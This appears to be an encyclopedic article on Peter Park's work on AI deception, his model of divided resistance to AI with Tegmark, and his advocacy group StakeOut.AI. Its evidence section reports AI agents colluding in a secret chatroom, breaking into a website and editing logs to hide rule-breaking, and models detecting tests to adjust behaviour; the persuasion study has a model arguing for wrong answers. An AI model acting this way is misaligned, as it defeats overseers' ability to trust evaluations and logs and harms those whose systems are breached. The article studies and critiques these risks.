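The survey proposes that regulators treat any AI system capable of deception as "high-risk" or "unacceptable-risk" by default, the top two of the four risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems at the highest level. The developer of a high-risk system would have to assess and reduce its risks, document it, log its outputs and allow for human oversight. The survey also proposes that the law make the developer delay release until reliable tests show that the system is trustworthy.

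Because the survey's definition is so broad, this default would cover almost every chatbot that existed in 2023. The rule on delayed release also depends on safety tests, and Park and his coauthors fear that deceptive systems will learn to cheat on them.

Park and colleagues also call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require chatbots to introduce themselves as AI and AI-generated images to carry a visible mark, such as a thick red border. Since users could remove such marks, companies would add hidden statistical watermarks or keep searchable databases of what their systems produce. Such a law would cover GPT-4's claim to be a person with poor eyesight, but not flattery from a chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI.

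The last proposal is to fund research on detecting and reducing deception. Researchers can check whether a system's answers are consistent, but training a system to pass such checks might teach it to lie more consistently. They can also build "lie detectors" that compare a model's output with its internal representation of what is true. The authors distinguish truthfulness, saying things that are true, from honesty, saying what one's internal representations indicate. Training for truthfulness could backfire, since a model with a more accurate picture of the world is also better equipped to deceive. The authors therefore want separate methods for training honesty. In these proposals, they give more importance to looking inside models than Park had in 2022.

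### Whether it is deception

Most people use the word "deception" to mean intentionally misleading someone. When the survey came out in *Patterns*, Williams (2024) raised the objection in *AI systems are getting better at tricking us* that what people perceive as deception is AI "mindlessly achieving the goals we've set for it". On this view, the word implies a mind where there may not be one and can distract from the people who chose the goals.

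Park and colleagues reply that, for reducing risk, it matters whether a system behaves in ways that would count as deceptive in a human. A person who loses money to a false statement is no better off because the program that produced it had no intentions. They also answer the view that a language model only plays roles, arguing that deceptive roles can do harm too. They point out to critics who regard language models as mere predictors of the next word that only some predictions regularly leave people with false beliefs, and that researchers can observe this without settling what the model understands.

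They then argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals after all. According to functionalism, a leading theory in the philosophy of mind, a belief or desire is defined by its role in the whole system, not by the material it is made of. Mammals and octopuses both feel pain, for example, although their brains are very different. If the best explanation of Cicero's messages is that it wants to win, many functionalists would count this as evidence that it does. Other philosophers think beliefs and desires require a particular kind of internal representation, and the authors leave open whether AI systems have it.

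The first reply is convincing where the harm comes directly from the false belief, as in fraud. It is less convincing as support for the argument about losing control, which concerns systems that recognise a test and deliberately hide what they would do outside it. Neither a robot hand that fools a camera nor a chatbot that repeats a myth about cracking knuckles is evidence of that ability. Park and colleagues concede that strategic deception is the clearest case and that imitation and sycophancy are more complicated, but they count all of these when they conclude that AI has learned to deceive. Dropping intention from the definition gave them many more examples, but most provide little evidence about the risk that worries them most.

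### Reception and later evidence

Park, Goldstein and colleagues promoted the survey widely from the start. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, they said they hoped that "building common knowledge" of the problem would move researchers and policymakers to act. They also made their case to general readers in an article in The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*.

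Publication in *Patterns* brought international press coverage. AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) began by describing current AI systems as "designed to be honest", which was Meta's aim for Cicero but makes no sense for a poker program. MIT News highlighted Park's warning in the Guardian's coverage that as AI becomes better at deception, "the dangers they pose to society will become increasingly serious". Park told Courthouse News that nobody could rule out an autonomous AI that systematically deceives people in pursuit of a long-term goal, and he named human extinction as a possible consequence.

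*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey by other researchers, bases its definition of deception on the study of animal signalling, which also avoids the question of intention. It goes further than Park and his co-authors, concluding that systems with enough capability and incentive will inevitably behave deceptively under the right external conditions.

The evidence of strategic deception is much stronger now than in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of 1,206 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but they began exchanging messages and planned to cheat (Santos Paulo, 2026, *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*). About 700 of them broke into the website of Hugging Face, an AI company, and agents then tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules. In a November lecture, Paul Christiano, the founder of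 the Alignment Research Center, said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

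## The paper with Tegmark, StakeOut.AI and his present role

In October 2023, two months after the first version of the deception survey, Park and Tegmark (2023) asked in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* why people whose livelihoods AI threatens do so little to resist it together. They argued that the threat reaches people at different times. Some artists, actors and writers were already losing work to AI. Lawyers mostly were not, and had little reason to spend money helping those who were. But by the time AI threatens the lawyers, the artists may have no income or influence left to help them.

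Park and Tegmark fear this will lead to "disempowerment", in which people whose work nobody needs would lose their bargaining power over the economy, and eventually over politics and society. Digital artists are their main example of waiting too long. In 2022, AI-generated pictures were promising but could not yet replace an illustrator, and many artists thought the danger was overhyped. A year later, the pictures were much better and artists were losing income because of them.

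### A model of unity and division

In the model, the "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help human workers instead of replacing them, and the "AI replacement movement" wants to prevent such restrictions. The pro-human movement has m separate parts and its opponent has n. They fight a series of battles, which could be lawsuits, strikes or votes on a law. The pro-human movement wins the whole conflict once it is n battles ahead, and loses once it is m battles behind. Mathematicians call this process gambler's ruin, after a gambler who keeps betting until he reaches a target or goes broke.

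Splitting up has a cost and a benefit. It spreads a side's strength more thinly, so the side is weaker in every battle, but the side can also survive more defeats. Let s be the total strength of the AI side divided by that of the pro-human side. The pro-human side's odds in any one battle are n to sm, and its chance of winning the conflict is

q = (1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m+n)), where k = sm/n,

or m/(m + n) if k is exactly 1. Park and Tegmark prove that when s is large enough, q is highest at m = 1 and falls towards zero as m grows. Complete unity is therefore the best response to a sufficiently strong opponent. The proof also covers versions of the model in which luck matters more or less, or in which one side has an advantage when fighting on its own ground.

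The members then decide whether to unite, and any member can veto the union. Uniting reduces each member's payoff by c, whether or not their side wins. If their side wins, each member gets a benefit b in every later period. A member who discounts the future at rate r values these benefits at b/(e^r − 1) in total, and gains from uniting if the increase in q multiplied by that value is more than c.

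To illustrate with an example that is not from the paper, suppose that both sides have two parts and that the AI side is twice as strong in total. If the pro-human side stays divided, k is 2 and its chance of winning is (1 − 4)/(1 − 16), or 1/5. If it unites, k is 1 and the chance is 1/3. Suppose someone asks a lawyer for $1,000 towards this union. Victory would be worth $1,000 a year to her, and she values each year at 90% of the year before, so victory is worth $9,000 to her in total. Uniting raises the chance of victory by 2/15, which is worth $1,200 to her, so she pays. If she valued each year at only half the year before, victory would be worth $1,000 in total and the higher chance only $133, so she would refuse.

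Park and Tegmark call a member who discounts the future this heavily "myopic". They describe four other weaknesses. "Naive" members underestimate how much AI will harm them, so they set b too low. "Collaborationist" members expect to be better off if the AI side wins, which makes b negative. The last two come from misjudging s. The table shows what the more patient lawyer would conclude from different beliefs about the AI side's strength.

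| Believed strength of the AI side (s) | Chance if divided | Chance if united | Value of uniting, before the $1,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ("complacent") | 99% | 95% | −$360 |
| 2 (correct) | 20% | 33% | $1,200 |
| 20 ("defeatist") | 0.2% | 0.9% | $59 |

A lawyer won't give money if she is complacent and thinks her side will win anyway, or defeatist and thinks it will lose anyway. Campaigners therefore have the difficult job of convincing people that AI is powerful enough to threaten them soon, but not so powerful that resistance is pointless.

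The complacent lawyer's figures also show that complete unity is not always best in the model. A completely united movement loses the conflict if it loses the first battle, because it has no other part to fall back on. Against a weak opponent, a movement does better with a second part in reserve. In this example, uniting helps whenever s is above 2/3. But if the AI side were equal in total strength and split into ten parts, a pro-human movement with four parts would win 97% of the time and a united one only 90%. Uniting would be best only if the AI side were at least about two and a half times as strong. Park and Tegmark assume that s is high enough, citing the industry's money and the steady improvement of its models, but they do not estimate it. It is also hard to say how many parts an industry has when its companies compete with one another.

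The veto is a more serious problem. Economists often explain why large groups fail to act by pointing to free riding. A law that restricts AI would protect even people who did nothing to get it passed, so each of them is tempted to let others do the work. In the model nobody can do this, since one refusal stops the union for everyone, so solidarity is probably harder to achieve in reality than in the model. The veto also means that if nobody supports uniting, no single member can change the outcome by switching sides. Park and Tegmark examine whether unanimous support would last, but not how a divided movement could reach it.

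Park and Tegmark take their evidence from history. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created the anti-littering group Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements blamed individuals for packaging waste. According to Park and Tegmark, this divided environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted less packaging. They also cite the Second World War, when 36,000 British troops in North Africa defeated an Italian force of 150,000 whose positions were too far apart to support each other. They call the evidence preliminary. They chose cases in which division harmed the divided side, and did not check how often united movements lose or divided ones win.

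Park and Tegmark also match public statements by people in the AI industry to the five weaknesses. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which they list under complacency. They class as defeatism Amodei's remark that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. They acknowledge that such statements do not prove an intention to divide anyone. A statement's effect on morale is also not evidence of whether it is true, and Amodei may be right about who would build AI if people with a conscience refused.

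Park and Tegmark find the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike more encouraging. After 146 days the writers won a contract with significant protections against AI, and the actors' union later won protections of its own. Park and Tegmark think the writers succeeded partly because they acted while they still had leverage. They also argue that the studios misjudged their position, since companies that generate video with AI might eventually replace studios as well as actors.

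### The case for a public campaign

Park had been making a similar argument in online discussions among effective altruists. In 2023 he responded to a guide to careers in AI safety by proposing another category of work, raising public awareness of the dangers of AGI. He thought this might be some of the most valuable work, because making AI safe by technical means might take too long or prove impossible, while governance was "bottlenecked by public support". He thought governments were unlikely to adopt measures such as tracking advanced chips or monitoring data centres worldwide until enough people were worried. The guide's author expected public support to become less of an obstacle as more powerful systems appeared. Park hoped so too, but feared that a catastrophe might come first.

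Park was confident that the public would side with him once it understood what was happening. He wrote that when he told people who worked far from AI about OpenAI's goal of building AGI, they immediately saw it as dystopian. In his view, they held back only because they did not think AGI was close. Their reactions are weak evidence about the public as a whole, because they were people Park happened to talk to and they heard about the goal from someone who opposed it.

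Park expected AGI to leave many people "jobless, purposeless, and angry". He wanted campaigners to tell them truthfully that AI companies were responsible, so they would not blame a scapegoat. He also wanted policies ready for governments to adopt after the first major AI disaster.

### StakeOut.AI

Park put these ideas into practice through StakeOut.AI, a nonprofit that he directed and had founded in 2023 with Harry Luk, who had previously worked in business, and a third person. Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (3)*, part of a long podcast interview released in 2024, omits the third founder's name because of the requirements of her later position.

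The strategy closely followed the paper with Tegmark. StakeOut.AI wanted to bring current victims, such as artists and women targeted by sexual deepfakes, into the same movement as parents who feared that AI would one day replace their children. It would then use petitions and the media to press governments for laws to keep AI as an aid to people. Luk presented this as an addition to the usual AI safety approach of privately persuading experts and officials.

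StakeOut.AI's best-known work was a scorecard comparing proposals for governing AI. Tegmark presented it at the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, as part of the Future of Life Institute's proposals. The scorecard reached an influential audience, but Tegmark's presentation is not a sign of independent support, because he was Park's supervisor and a co-founder of the institute. StakeOut.AI named no government that had changed its policy because of the scorecard.

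StakeOut.AI also held a webinar to warn Hollywood actors about the threat to their jobs. It sent comments to the US Copyright Office, the White House Office of Management and Budget and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It circulated open letters, and Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)* links to one calling for an international treaty on AI. In the New York Times, the group criticised people in the industry who, in its words, think humanity should "roll over and let the robots overtake us". None of this shows that any actor negotiated a better contract or that any agency changed a rule as a result.

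StakeOut.AI's work on the European Union's AI Act is just as hard to assess. Late in the negotiations, governments, companies and campaign groups fought over whether the Act should cover foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. Industry lobbyists tried to weaken the rules, while StakeOut.AI worked for the Act's passage. The final Act regulates general-purpose models, but nobody has isolated what this small American nonprofit contributed.

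The group also started three petitions, one for AI safety regulation in general, one for a ban on deepfakes, and one for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities). The magazine Reason reported that a bill to ban superintelligence reached the US Congress in September 2026, but no evidence connects the bill to the petition.

When Luk introduced StakeOut.AI to effective altruists, he asked several kinds of reader to stop reading, including people who did not mind "being enslaved by robot overlords" and people who insisted that the only way to prevent extinction was to work on safety while continuing to make AI more capable. This was a strange way to begin for a group that wanted a "united front", since many AI safety researchers held something like the second view. One reader replied that a grassroots campaign might make sense but could do a lot of harm, and that the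 announcement showed little understanding of the trade-offs. Another asked whether a peaceful handover from biological humans to digital ones might be good. Luk said he had not thought about this, and that for now the aim was to protect humans "born into this world from a human womb".

StakeOut.AI closed in late February 2024 because no grantmaker would fund it, according to Into AI Safety. Luk believed that effective altruists, who finance much of the work on AI safety, treated grassroots campaigning as almost taboo, and this may have hurt the group's chances. The group may also have hurt its own chances by putting projects ahead of fundraising in its first months and by offering no estimate of its cost-effectiveness, which Luk knew these funders would expect.

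### Copyright, whistleblowers and open weights

In the 2024 interview Park discussed the next "battlegrounds" over AI, many of which come from his paper with Tegmark. One is copyright. In 2023 artists were suing companies that had trained image generators on their work, but a judge said he was inclined to dismiss most of one prominent case and let the artists file again. Park and Tegmark thought the artists were struggling partly because too few capable lawyers were willing to help them. They suggested that more lawyers might volunteer if they realised AI could soon replace them too.

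A simpler explanation is that freelance illustrators cannot pay lawyers much. By the time of the interview, the New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. The Times could hire a prominent law firm, Susman Godfrey, whether or not the firm's lawyers feared for their own jobs.

Park also wanted more support for whistleblowers, including legal advice and contacts in government and the press. In the model's terms, an insider who exposes wrongdoing helps divide the AI side. If the AI side in the earlier example had three parts instead of two, a united pro-human movement's chance of winning would rise from 33% to 42%. The interview covered Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had publicly warned about the company's image generator.

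This is in tension with how Park and Tegmark write about people who work in AI. They use the word "collaborationist" for specialists who earn large salaries by automating other people's jobs. They object that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had urged people to embrace their succession by AI, gained a new business partnership "instead of being shunned". Moral pressure may persuade some people to leave the industry, but potential whistleblowers are insiders too, and they may be less willing to trust a movement that regards them as traitors.

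Park and his interviewer also discussed open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. They talked about the creation of child sexual abuse images and the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

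The rules Park and his co-authors proposed in the deception survey would make it hard to release model weights openly, because a developer cannot log the outputs of a copy running on someone else's computer or ensure that a human oversees it.

The main opposing view is that regulators should consider only the danger that open models add to what people could already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that research up to then was too limited to say how much open models added to risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Open models also have benefits, because outside researchers can examine them and a few companies have less control over the technology. The main disagreement is over how to act while the additional risk is uncertain.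 Supporters of openness want evidence of it before they accept restrictions, but Park and Tegmark warn in their paper that waiting for clear signs of a threat can mean acting too late.

### His present role

According to the paper with Tegmark, MIT's physics department funded Park. The Conversation lists him as a postdoctoral associate there, with the dates "2023–present", but also as the director of StakeOut.AI, so at least part of his profile is out of date. The Future of Life Institute lists him in its 2023 class of fellows but gives no end date for the fellowship.

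His latest dated work is a May 2025 study with 40 authors, led by Schoenegger, his collaborator on the forecasting experiments. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could influence people taking an online quiz. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and chatted with either Claude or a human persuader during the quiz. The human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose an assigned answer. Chance determined whether the assigned answer to each question was right or wrong. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

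When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 46% of the time if Claude argued for it and 35% if a human did. When it was right, the figures were 89% and 85%. Some people would have chosen the assigned answer anyway, so the difference between Claude and the humans is more informative than either figure alone. We can learn more about deception from this experiment than from many of the examples in Park's survey, because it measured how many people the false claims misled. It did not test whether Claude would deceive anyone on its own initiative, since the researchers had told it which answer to promote.

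*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version that adds a second experiment with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu, Salvi and colleagues report that the language models' persuasiveness depended on the model and wore off over repeated interactions, while that of humans did not. They suggest that the models may have been more persuasive because they expressed more conviction. The revision lists Park's affiliation as MIT, but it is itself undated and does not establish where he works at the end of 2026.
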